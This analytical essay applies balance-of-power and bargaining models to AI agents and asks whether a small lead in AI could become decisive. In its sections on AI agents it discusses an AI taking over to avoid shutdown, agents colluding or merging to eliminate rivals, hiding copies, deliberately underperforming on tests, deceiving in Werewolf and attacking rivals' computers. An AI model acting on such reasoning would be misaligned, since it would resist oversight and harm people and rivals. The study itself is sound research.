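There is a lot of theory about systems of three great powers, but few such systems have existed. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, examines three ancient and early medieval cases and counts their "central wars", meaning intense wars that involve most of the great powers and could threaten the survival of at least one.

| Powers, strongest first | Approximate troops | Central wars | How it ended |
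|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Seleucid Empire, Macedon (281–202 BC) | 70,000–75,000; 60,000–70,000; 40,000 | 4 | Egypt fell into civil war, the other two attacked it, and Rome stepped in |
| Wei, Wu, Shu in China (214–264) | 500,000; 230,000; 102,000 | 3 | Wei conquered Shu, and Wu fell soon afterwards |
| Eastern Wei, Liang, Western Wei in China (535–577) | 200,000; 100,000; 50,000 | 2 | Western Wei's successor conquered Eastern Wei's |

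In systems of three great powers, a central war broke out about every 19 years, compared with every 35 years in systems of two and every 39 in systems of more than three. Motin concludes that three is the most warlike number and contrasts this with Wagner's more benign picture. But Motin sets survival aside to study war, and Wagner's main claim is that the actors in a system of three tend to survive, which is compatible with frequent wars.

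The way the systems ended counts more strongly against it, since each lost at least one great power within 80 years. Motin also left out several three-power systems that lasted only a few years, because they offered too little to learn from. The three systems in the table therefore probably make three-power systems look more durable than they usually are.

The troop numbers also allow a rough test of the rule that a power with more than half wins. By that rule, Wei, with about 60% of the troops, should have eliminated Wu and Shu at once, and Eastern Wei, with about 57%, should have done the same to its rivals. Yet their systems lasted about 50 and 40 years, and Eastern Wei's successor state eventually lost to the power that had started weakest. The eastern Mediterranean system, where no power had half the troops, lasted longest, at nearly 80 years. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and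 the numbers come from different years within each period.

Geography explains part of the delay. The Yangzi river protected Wu, mountains protected Shu, and Wei had to spread its army along long borders. Niou and Ordeshook (1987) add geography to their model in *The Geographical Imperatives of the Balance of Power in 3-Country Systems* and show that only certain countries can then act as a balancer, the role Britain played in the 18th and 19th centuries. So shares of power alone aren't enough to tell who will come to a victim's aid.

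Other parts of the record fit the theory better. The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars, the strongest started two, and the weakest started none. This resembles the case in which B attacks C and A has to help. Motin similarly argues that the second power wants to replace the leader and expects that the third won't dare to help the leader win. The two weaker powers also tended to side against the strongest, though not always openly.

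When a power began to collapse, however, its neighbours rushed to take what they could. Macedon and the Seleucid Empire secretly agreed to divide Egypt's territories. Wu first tried to save Shu by attacking Wei, and when that failed, it tried to seize Shu's eastern lands before Wei could. Each feared what would happen if its rival took everything. The same fear saves the victim in Wagner's game, but in these cases it hastened the victim's end, perhaps because the victim was already collapsing and could not be saved.

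### The cost of war and hidden strength

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, conclude only that "there exists at least one world", an abstract one, in which rivals can all survive without enforceable agreements. An earlier version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compares that world to the frictionless planes of physics. Much of what the abstraction leaves out is the destruction war causes. In the simplest models, the winners gain exactly what the losers lose.

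This can make peace more likely. Suppose the shares are 40, 30 and 30, and the two weaker actors fight each other to a draw. If each loses more than a third of its power, the third actor will have more than half of what remains and can then eliminate both. Foreseeing this gives the weaker actors a good reason not to fight.

But the losses from war also discourage rescue. A victim in Wagner's game survives because another actor turns on its attacker in time. If joining the fight would bring heavy losses, that actor may wait and hope that the victim and the attacker exhaust each other. Macedon seems to have repeatedly left the fighting against Egypt to the Seleucids, and Antony did nothing for Lepidus. An actor that waits too long may find that the attacker won easily and is now too strong to stop.

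In a 1989 book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose add geography, growth and the cost of war to the model. Growth matters because an actor that expects to fall behind may attack while it still can.

Uncertainty about strength causes a different problem. Powell assumes that both sides agree on who would probably win, and in the other models everyone knows everyone's exact power. Actor A, which saved itself by ceding 20 to B, relied on knowing B's exact power. If B had secretly held 32 instead of 30, it would have ended up with 52 against the other two's combined 50, and could have eliminated them both. If A had offered only 15 to guard against this, and B really had 30, B would have ended up with 45 and could still have gained by joining C's attack. The system freezes only if one side has exactly half of the total power, so a victim that has to estimate its rivals' strength can easily give too little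 or too much.

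## What do AI agents change in that theory?

Most of these models assume that rivals cannot make binding promises, that their strength is fixed, that everyone knows how strong they are, and that their number can only fall. AI agents might break all four assumptions. The models come from economics and political science and are not about AI, so applying their results to AI agents is an untested inference.

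### When conspirators can trust each other

Actors A, B and C, with powers of 3, 4 and 5, live in peace only because each fears that a partner in an attack would turn on it next. If A and B are AI agents that can commit not to attack each other, perhaps by running programs that both have read, they no longer have that fear. Their combined power of 7 exceeds C's 5, so they remove C and the balance ends. If they share the benefits in proportion to power, A's share rises from 25% to 43% and B's from 33% to 57%. Either would get less by teaming up with C, because C is stronger and would claim a larger share than the other partner would.

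The promise need not be permanent. *A Model of Balance of Power When N>2*, by Khovanskaya, Egorov and Sonin, finds that even "transitory binding agreements" make a minimal coalition possible and destroy the stability of a large one. The paper uses its model to illustrate both the long peace among Europe's great powers after 1815 and the realignment that led to war in 1914.

A temporary promise could be enough, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose B will remove A as soon as their promise expires. A must choose between 25% of the benefits permanently and 43% until the promise expires. If A values each round's benefits at 0.9 times those of the round before, it does better by joining B if the promise lasts at least nine rounds.

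But all three agents could equally bind themselves to peace. C would sign at once. A and B would refuse if they were sure of each other, but C can make them less sure by offering A half of everything. B can then outbid C, and the bidding can go on without end, because any two agents can always take the third's share and divide it. The bidding stops only when two of the agents, or all three, can no longer back out of an agreement.

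Suppose each pair is equally likely to be the first to make a binding agreement. A can then expect about 27% of the benefits, B 34% and C 39%, compared with 25%, 33% and 42% in peace. If the fight would destroy more than about 7% of what they are fighting over, all three prefer peace. So a binding peace is attractive while nobody knows who would be left out. It becomes much less attractive to A and B if they run on the same model, or have the same developer, and can bind each other months before either could bind C.

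A peace of this kind also needs more than a program equilibrium, because A and B could change their programs together. Tennenholtz's programs only make it unprofitable for one agent to change its program alone.

### Attacking before it is too late

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational rivals fight when war is so costly that they should nearly always be able to find a settlement both prefer. One reason they may fail to find one is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like a deal but one of them could not be held to it later.

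Shifting power creates this problem. Suppose two rivals divide a prize worth 1 per round, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for good. The declining side would win a war now with probability p, but from the next round on with only probability q. A war reduces each side's payoff by c, once, and each side values a payoff next round at δ times the same payoff now.

- **War now** is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to the declining side.
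- **The best possible peace** is worth 1 + δ[q/(1 − δ) − c]. The rival can hand over the whole prize this round. Once it is stronger, though, it will give only as much as the declining side could get by fighting then.

The declining side attacks if war is worth more. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

p − δq > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)².

The reasoning is Fearon's. Niou and Ordeshook had also modelled preventive war, in a system of several states, in 1987.

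Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 1 and p is 0.6. War now is then worth 5 to the declining side. If q is 0.3, the best possible peace is worth 2.8 to it, so it attacks. If q is 0.55, that peace is worth 5.05, so the declining side doesn't attack.

The war in the first case leaves both sides worse off than a permanent split that gave the declining side anything between 50% and 70% of the prize. But the declining side knows that from the next round on, its rival could give it only 20% without provoking a war.

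Whether the declining side attacks depends heavily on how fast its chance of winning falls. If the chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in six steps of 0.05, one per round, the condition for attack is never met. Negotiating more often would not make a fast decline safer. If the two sides bargain every month instead of every year, the rising side can hand over at most a month's worth of the prize before the next shift.

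Under this theory, the main danger with AI agents is a sudden jump in capability, since a new training method could do in one step what used to take a state decades. In the extreme case, the declining side expects to be so weak next round that it would surrender everything without a fight. With the same patience and cost of war, it attacks now if it has more than a 20% chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a related argument about states, that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

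Patience makes an attack more likely here, although it helped the two ticket agents. With δ at 0.99 and everything else unchanged, the declining side attacks even when q is 0.55, because it cares more about the later rounds in which it will be weaker. A separate problem is that patience doesn't keep the peace when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because a dead victim can't punish the betrayal.

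AI agents might be very patient, because they have no natural lifespan and no elections to face. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a single AI that earns a steady reward until people shut it down. It can end that risk by taking over, which always succeeds in the model. If the chance of a shutdown is 1% per round and the AI's patience is 0.9, it does better by not taking over, even if a takeover carries no penalty. If its patience is 0.99, it does better by taking over unless the penalty exceeds about 49 rounds of reward.

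Saklakov also proves that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, no stable peace exists, because people who foresee the attack will act first. The paper has no theorems about several AIs, but a weaker AI facing a patient stronger one seems to have the same reason to act first.

Powell (2006) shows that the same mechanism also operates when states bargain over something that affects their future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis. Computing power has this effect for AI agents. An agent that hands over chips to keep the peace will face a stronger rival the next time they bargain.

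Binding promises would help with all of this. If the rising agent could permanently commit to a 60–40 split, the declining one would have no reason to attack. So the ability to make binding promises, which ends the balance of 3, 4 and 5, could also prevent a war between two agents whose strengths are shifting.

It is less clear that AI agents could make promises that last long enough. Developers keep replacing their models, and a promise built into one version does not bind the next. To last, a promise would have to bind the developer as well or be built into a system that neither side controls.

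### How many actors are there?

When actors are nearly equal in power, Acemoglu and colleagues find that only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. States seldom split or merge, but an AI agent with spare hardware can copy itself in minutes. That could turn a stable group of three into a group of four, in which three members can safely remove the fourth.

An agent might even gain by splitting without adding any power. Suppose C divides its power of 5 between two independent agents with 2.6 and 2.4. A can now safely join both of them against B, because afterwards none of the three will be stronger than the other two combined. Together they have 8 against B's 4. A's share of the benefits rises, and C's two parts end up with a combined 62.5%, up from the 42% C had alone.

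But A has to be sure that the parts are independent. If they secretly act as one, they have 5 against A's 3 and will remove it next. Exact halves would be just as bad for A, because neither half could remove the other, so the two could safely remove A.

Counting the copies of an AI agent is a poor way to count independent actors. In Anthropic's experiments, three copies with conflicting orders sabotaged one another, while hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents formed a coalition. To judge the balance of power, an outsider would have needed to know what orders the agents had and whether they could communicate with one another. Their ability to communicate changed during OpenAI's test.

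Merging can end a balance in one step. Actors with powers of 3, 7, 11 and 20 are all safe in the model, partly because the weakest won't help the strongest if it would be removed next. If the weakest and strongest merge into one agent that pursues both their goals, the weakest no longer has that reason to refuse. The merged agent has 23 against 18 and can remove the others. If it weights the two sets of goals in proportion to power, the weakest actor's goals get 13% of everything, up from 7%, so that actor has good reason to accept the merger.

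In the models, an eliminated actor never comes back, but an AI agent could survive by hiding a copy of itself. This favours balance, because a coalition has less to gain from attacking an agent it can't be sure of eliminating for good.

### Strength that nobody else can see

Fearon's other explanation for war is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate that strength.

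Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If "almost certain" meant 95%, the two estimates add up to 145%. A division of the disputed territory could then satisfy both sides only if they expected their combined losses from fighting to equal at least 45% of the value of what was at stake.

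Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about the recent reforms in its own army. But it could not simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

AI agents could easily face a worse version of the same difficulty. An agent that has found a way into its rival's computers can't prove it without showing the rival what to fix. A developer can also keep its best model private, and an agent that benefits from looking weak can deliberately do badly on a test. If agents could reliably inspect each other's code, they would have a solution that Japan and Russia lacked, but an agent that reveals everything to its rival also reveals its weaknesses.

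The Concert of Europe, the system of cooperation among the great powers in the early 19th century, gives some idea of what stability would require. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) argues that it lasted because each power's benefits roughly matched its military strength. The powers that could have upset the settlement had no reason to, and those that could resist changes had reason to resist them. This fits Powell's earlier result that war is least likely when possessions match strength. But the great powers of 1815 had just tested one another's strength in more than twenty years of war.

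AI agents whose capabilities kept jumping would have to renegotiate repeatedly, without such a test. In Powell's example, a 20-point gap between what a state holds and its chance of winning gives a 16% chance of war. If ten jumps each opened a gap of that size, and the two sides closed it peacefully whenever they avoided war, the chance of at least one war would be about 83%. The exact figure depends on Powell's assumptions about the cost of war, but modest risks add up when power shifts often.

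### Coalition experiments with language models

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether real AI agents form stable coalitions. They used six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which sorted themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. In each round, the agents considered whether to change teams, and one could move. They counted the result as stable if no agent chose to move, and as unstable if agents were still moving after 30 rounds. They ran 400 trials for each method.

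| How agents chose a team | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Asked directly for a preference | 41.8% |
| Joined whichever team was worth most at once | 52.1% |
| Reasoned step by step | 58.4% |
| Compared skills, value and coordination costs in a set order | 73.2% |

With the last method, groups running only on Claude were stable 81.2% of the time, those on GPT-4 78.5% and those on Llama 62.3%. Mixed groups were less stable than the Claude and GPT-4 groups but answered more questions correctly.

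Much of the instability came from agents that changed their minds. In one trial, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team. When asked directly, agents gave the same answer to the same comparison only 64% of the time, and the last method raised this to 86%. These rates come from models released in 2024, and newer models are probably more consistent.

Reading these rates as evidence about balance has a deeper problem. Guo and colleagues' formula for a team's value subtracts a penalty for coordination and divides the rest equally. By that formula, each of the six agents gets at least 0.51 by working alone and at most 0.19 in a pair, and larger teams do worse still. Agents that followed it would all have worked alone, but teams formed and lasted. The rates therefore seem to measure how steadily agents stuck to their answers more than how well they judged their own interests.

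Guo and colleagues also checked only whether any agent wanted to move alone. Their check would have missed two agents that wanted to leave together, as A and B do when they turn on C.

Above all, no agent in these teams could eliminate another. An agent that chose bad partners lost a little value and could move again in a later round. It never had to predict whom its partners would turn on next, and in the model of 3, 4 and 5 only that prediction keeps the peace. An agent that looks cooperative when mistakes do little harm could behave quite differently when a mistake would eliminate it.

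Most other experiments have a similar gap. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that earlier group simulations gave every agent the same options or imposed rules from outside, and that none gave one agent the right to take everything left in a shared pool. It introduces SovSim, a simulation in which one agent has that right. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to test international relations theories about the causes of conflict, and studies the agents' private reasoning as well as their choices.

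AI agents have played games with elimination. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes agents playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the secret killers among them and vote suspects out. The agents claimed false identities, made up stories and manipulated the group to get rid of rivals. This can show that language models are able to deceive a group, but it doesn't test the balance of power, because Werewolf rewards lying by design and assigns the sides at the start. A test of the balance of power would have to let agents choose their own allies, keep what they took from the losers and decide whether to attack at all.

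## Can a small lead grow into a decisive one?

In most of the models so far, a balance ends as soon as one actor is stronger than all the others combined. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI breakthrough could make one project that strong even if it started only slightly ahead. According to Productivity Readers' summary of the book, a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with its rivals and set up a singleton.

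The argument has four steps:

1. One project makes the breakthrough first.
2. Its lead grows, because better AI helps it to improve its AI faster.
3. It can turn that capability into power over others.
4. Its rivals cannot copy the breakthrough in time.

All four steps have to hold. If each had a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole argument would have a 24% chance. The first step is close to certain because exact ties are rare, so most of the dispute is about how far ahead the first project will be and what happens next. The answer also matters to governments. *counter considerations on ai arms races* points out that the usual case for the United States to build powerful AI before China rests on several unstated premises, including that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.

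### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose a project's capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^φ. The exponent φ measures how much existing capability helps to produce more. If φ is 0, a project gains the same amount every month, however capable it is. If φ is 1, a project that is twice as capable gains twice as much, so capability doubles at regular intervals.

Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, three months later. The ratio between their capabilities can change even though the gap in time stays the same. In this table, the follower's initial growth rate would double its capability in a year if growth stayed exponential.

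| φ | Ratio at the start | After 2 years | After 2½ years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Shrinks towards 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Stays at 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 8.1 | Widens without limit |

In the last row, the leader's capability becomes infinite after about 2.6 years. Real capability can't become infinite, so some limit would have to slow the growth first, but by then the ratio could be enormous.

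If φ is exactly 1, a lead of L months gives a ratio of 2^(L/T), where T is the doubling time in months. For a three-month lead, the ratio is about 1.2 if capability doubles every twelve months, 2 if it doubles every three months, and 8 if it doubles every month.

Suppose capability translates directly into strength, and the leader faces four equal rivals, all three months behind. To outweigh all four together, the leader must be more than four times as capable as each one, so capability has to double in less than a month and a half. Against a single rival, any lead makes it the stronger side, but that may not be enough to win. By Polborn and Polborn's formula with k equal to 2, the leader wins about 59% of fights at a ratio of 1.2 and 98% at a ratio of 8.

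### Does AI research speed itself up?

Whether φ is above 1 is partly an empirical question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits φ into two effects. The first is how past ideas affect the search for new ones. New ideas have become harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and this effect alone would put φ well below 1. The second is that better AI can do more of the research.

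The case for runaway progress rests on the second effect. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, asked whether automated research could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster without extra chips. It is unclear from the historical record whether it could, because until recently AI did very little of the research.

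Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the second effect would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their estimate, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given amount of computing power does the work of about 15% more. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research. Progress can therefore accelerate by itself if each one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive, since that is enough to produce the next gain.

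They estimate that the actual gain is about 9%, so φ is below 1 on these numbers. But they describe the calculation as rough and think the gain has been rising lately.

A φ below 1 makes a head start fade, but it doesn't remove an advantage in people and chips. Suppose a follower permanently has half the leader's research effort, and neither learns from the other. On the same rough numbers, the follower ends up with about half the leader's algorithmic efficiency if AI contributes nothing to research, and only about a fifth if AI contributes the estimated 9% per point. Lasting differences in resources could therefore matter more than a few months' lead. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. Segal thinks smaller AI powers will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve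 itself and building it still takes huge amounts of computing power, energy and capital.

Progress might also accelerate and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI gets better at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, training still costs half as much as before. The leader would go through this spurt first and be up to twice as efficient until the follower went through it too and closed most of the gap. So a spurt gives the leader a temporary advantage, which is dangerous only if the leader can use it to do something with lasting effects.

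### What the tests of AI researchers show

Running experiments takes scarce chips, so a researcher who picks better experiments makes faster progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments on a single chip. On each problem, the researchers compared the model with the best of at least two human experts. The study used 24 experts in all.

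Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If everything that matters in AI research improved this fast, a three-month lead would give a twofold advantage. Buying more chips would not fully make up for this, because the advantage comes from moving sooner from one experiment to the next, and extra chips mostly allow more experiments at once.

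Models now reach a good solution sooner, but the quality of their final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model assess the originality of 540 final submissions, and it labeled none as having a genuinely new component. The submissions mostly tuned or combined known methods. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, as often happens in real research, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems that could be chance.

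The test also left out the choice of which problems to work on, and models seem weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

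Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which had left out the choice of experiments. With this addition, progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the plausible range of one uncertain parameter, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the result holds only in the upper half of that range, and it does not hold at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

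Much therefore depends on how close companies are to full automation. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But AI is already speeding that research up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's reviewers also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

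If the doubling time for capability falls from twelve months to six, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, instead of 1.2 times. That gain is noticeable but far from decisive.

The pace could still increase. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if their trend continued, the median date for superintelligence in one forecasting model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation. An early date would not necessarily make one company the winner, because several could go through an intelligence explosion together. In that case, the gaps between them would matter more than the date.

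### How many rounds of improvement fit into the lead?

Even with φ above 1, a leader pulls away only if its capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. Today a company usually has to train a new model to get a better one, which often takes three to six months, so a three-month lead covers at most one round of improvement. A one-day lead could be enough if an AI could rewrite itself within hours or even seconds, as early writers on the subject imagined. The size of each improvement also matters, because one very large improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage even where several small ones could not.

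There are reasons to expect fairly slow rounds of improvement and diminishing returns. Each further reduction in a model's error takes a much larger increase in computing power and data than the last. Algorithms have improved by a fairly constant percentage each year, but only while the field's budgets and workforce grew very quickly. New chips and power plants take months or years to build, however capable the AI that orders them.

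These reasons are weaker for improvements that don't require training a new model. Companies can rewrite the software around a model much faster than they can train its successor, and a future AI might learn new skills continuously, as people do. Nobody knows how far such improvements could go. Outsiders would also be more likely to miss them, since no new model would appear.

### Can rivals copy in time?

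Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get a decisive lead even without a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. He assumed that progress would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year lead in technology would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the last 300 years, so a lead of about four months to three years might be enough at this faster pace. Leads of that size are fairly common. A project could also increase its lead by using everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret. He put the chance that one project would get a decisive lead at 30% or more.

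In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later wrote that his "original argument was wrong" because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 90 secret ideas that its rival lacks. The rival is three years behind if it finds 30 ideas a year, but less than four months behind if it finds 300.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table shows this case, where the gap in time is fixed and only its value changes. But if 90% of a project's new ideas come from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind pushing both cars at once. The leader's advantage in time then shrinks dramatically, just as each month becomes more valuable.

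He still thought that a company doing about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up less than research, which would make it easier to keep secrets long enough to gain that advantage. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atom bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

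Today's companies treat their methods as worth hiding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid giving away information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is good evidence that Anthropic believes rivals could use what it knows, but weaker evidence that they couldn't work it out for themselves.

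Keeping its best model secret also deprives a company of revenue. Selling access would bring in money for chips and researchers, but it would also let rivals study what the model can do. Without that revenue, the company needs patient investors. Kokotajlo thought a leading project could run on investors' or government money for about five years. That may be harder now that training costs much more.

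### From capability to power

A better model doesn't automatically bring more power, although technical leads have sometimes done so in the past. Kokotajlo points out that ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. *The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*, cites the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but faced opponents with technology 20 to 30 years ahead. In both cases, though, the winners had already built the ships and weapons. An AI that has designed a better weapon still has to get someone to build it, and may lose its lead before the weapon is ready.

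Some routes to power are much faster than others. Winning elections takes years, and getting rich enough to buy up the world's chips or hire away every rival's staff would probably take more than a few months. But breaking into a rival's computers could take days. An attacker could delete the rival's models, or quietly introduce small errors into their training so that the rival never caught up. A short lead is therefore most dangerous if it brings an advantage in cyberattacks, though the leader might not use it that way.

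Kokotajlo also notes that a small group doesn't have to defeat a large one to control it. He imagines a company taking over the United States government from within, through lobbying, activism and some foul play. This kind of lead would be hard to recognise, since the official balance between states would look unchanged.

Whether a small lead can become decisive also depends on what the AI is good at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish capabilities that help AI research from the broader ones that the rest of the economy needs. Progress in AI research capabilities could accelerate without similar progress in the broader ones, because it is easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a strategy will work. A leader might then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in the other capabilities it needs to overpower anyone.

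Finally, rivals who can see that a lead is growing have good reason to unite before it becomes decisive, as players in strategy games usually do against whoever is winning. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult in AI, since sharing research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. But the coalition's members could also share a trained model, which takes little time to copy. The leader would then have to beat the coalition's best model running on all its members' chips.

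### How close are the leading companies?

Public evidence suggests that no company is far ahead. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* scores models on work in fields such as finance and software. On October 6, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 63.1%. The best Chinese model, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, scored 55.2%.

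These scores are hard to convert into months, and they cover only released models, so they would not reveal a company's secret lead. A better test would not completely solve the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Two recent breakthroughs give a rare glimpse of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. One was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture in computer science that any method for solving a certain basic logic problem needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic also published one, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on October 16. On December 5, the two companies jointly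 announced that each had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

Seeing this twice would be surprising if either company were years ahead of the other in these fields. The two cases also show that one company's secrecy doesn't stop another from making the same discovery. Near-ties are strong evidence against a one-year lead, but they barely distinguish a three-month lead from none. Suppose the time each company needs to solve a given problem varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of three months. If the companies are level on average, they finish within about two weeks of each other on 9% of problems. That falls to 7% if one is three months ahead and 0.2% if one is a year ahead.

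The dates are also less informative than they look. Anthropic's model found its algorithm on October 16, while OpenAI released its work on October 26, so the two discoveries may have been more or less than ten days apart. The companies chose to announce the cryptographic weaknesses together, so the announcement date reveals little about who found them first. Near-ties would be more likely, even between unequal rivals, if a public advance had put both problems within reach or one company had heard that the other was making progress. Two ties between the same two companies also provide no information about Google or any Chinese developer.

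Both discoveries were also mathematical. A model can search for a proof without a factory, an army or anyone's cooperation, so two companies that are equally good at mathematics could still differ greatly in how much power they could get from it. The cryptographic discovery is closer to being a source of power, because it concerns systems that people depend on. If capability doubles once a year, a company that is ten days ahead is only about 2% more capable in general. But if it were the only company able to break its rivals' encryption for those ten days, it might be able to copy their research, and the size of its lead in general capability would hardly matter.

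## Would the leader attack before its rivals could defend?

A company that could break encryption ten days before its rivals would gain little advantage in a fight if an attack took a month to prepare, but a large one if an attack took an afternoon and the rivals needed weeks to protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model based on these times to estimate whether the first powerful AI system would end up alone.

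### A race between attack and defence

The model concerns AI systems that plan ahead, seek power and act on their own. It uses four lengths of time to describe a race between two of them:

- **Takeoff time** is how long a new system needs before it acts on its own and is able to attack or defend.
- **Lag time** is how long after the start of the leader's takeoff the follower's takeoff begins.
- **Attack time** is how long a system then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
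- **Defence time** is how long it needs to plan and complete a defence.

The leader prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has not finished its defence, and fails against one that has. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes after takeoff time plus attack time. The follower's defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, so the leader prevails if

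attack time < lag time + defence time.

In the model, it therefore makes no difference whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years, as long as it is equally long for both systems. Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff matters. In an example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote from *Superintelligence*, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which progress is much faster, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. This changes nothing in the model, because a finished defence stops any attacker, however superior. That is hard to believe when the gap in capability is very large, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether a model based on relative strength would be better. If it would be, the reasons a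 lead might widen would matter again.

The condition favours the attacker. A follower that can defend as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, the defence is ready on day 101, a day too late. If both sides had fewer chips and needed 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150 and the defence would be ready on day 126, so the follower would survive. Slowing both sides down helps the follower because the lag stays the same. For the same reason, AI that speeds up attack and defence by the same factor helps the leader.

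### How likely is the leader to win?

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities instead. One way is to give each time a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (SD). The table shows their two cases, using days as an example unit.

| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Almost 1 |
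| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.003 |

In the second case, lag and defence together take 18 days on average, 12 fewer than the attack. If the three times vary independently, the difference has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if lag and defence take at least as long as the attack, which would put the difference at least 2.75 standard deviations from its average. The probability of this is about 0.3%.

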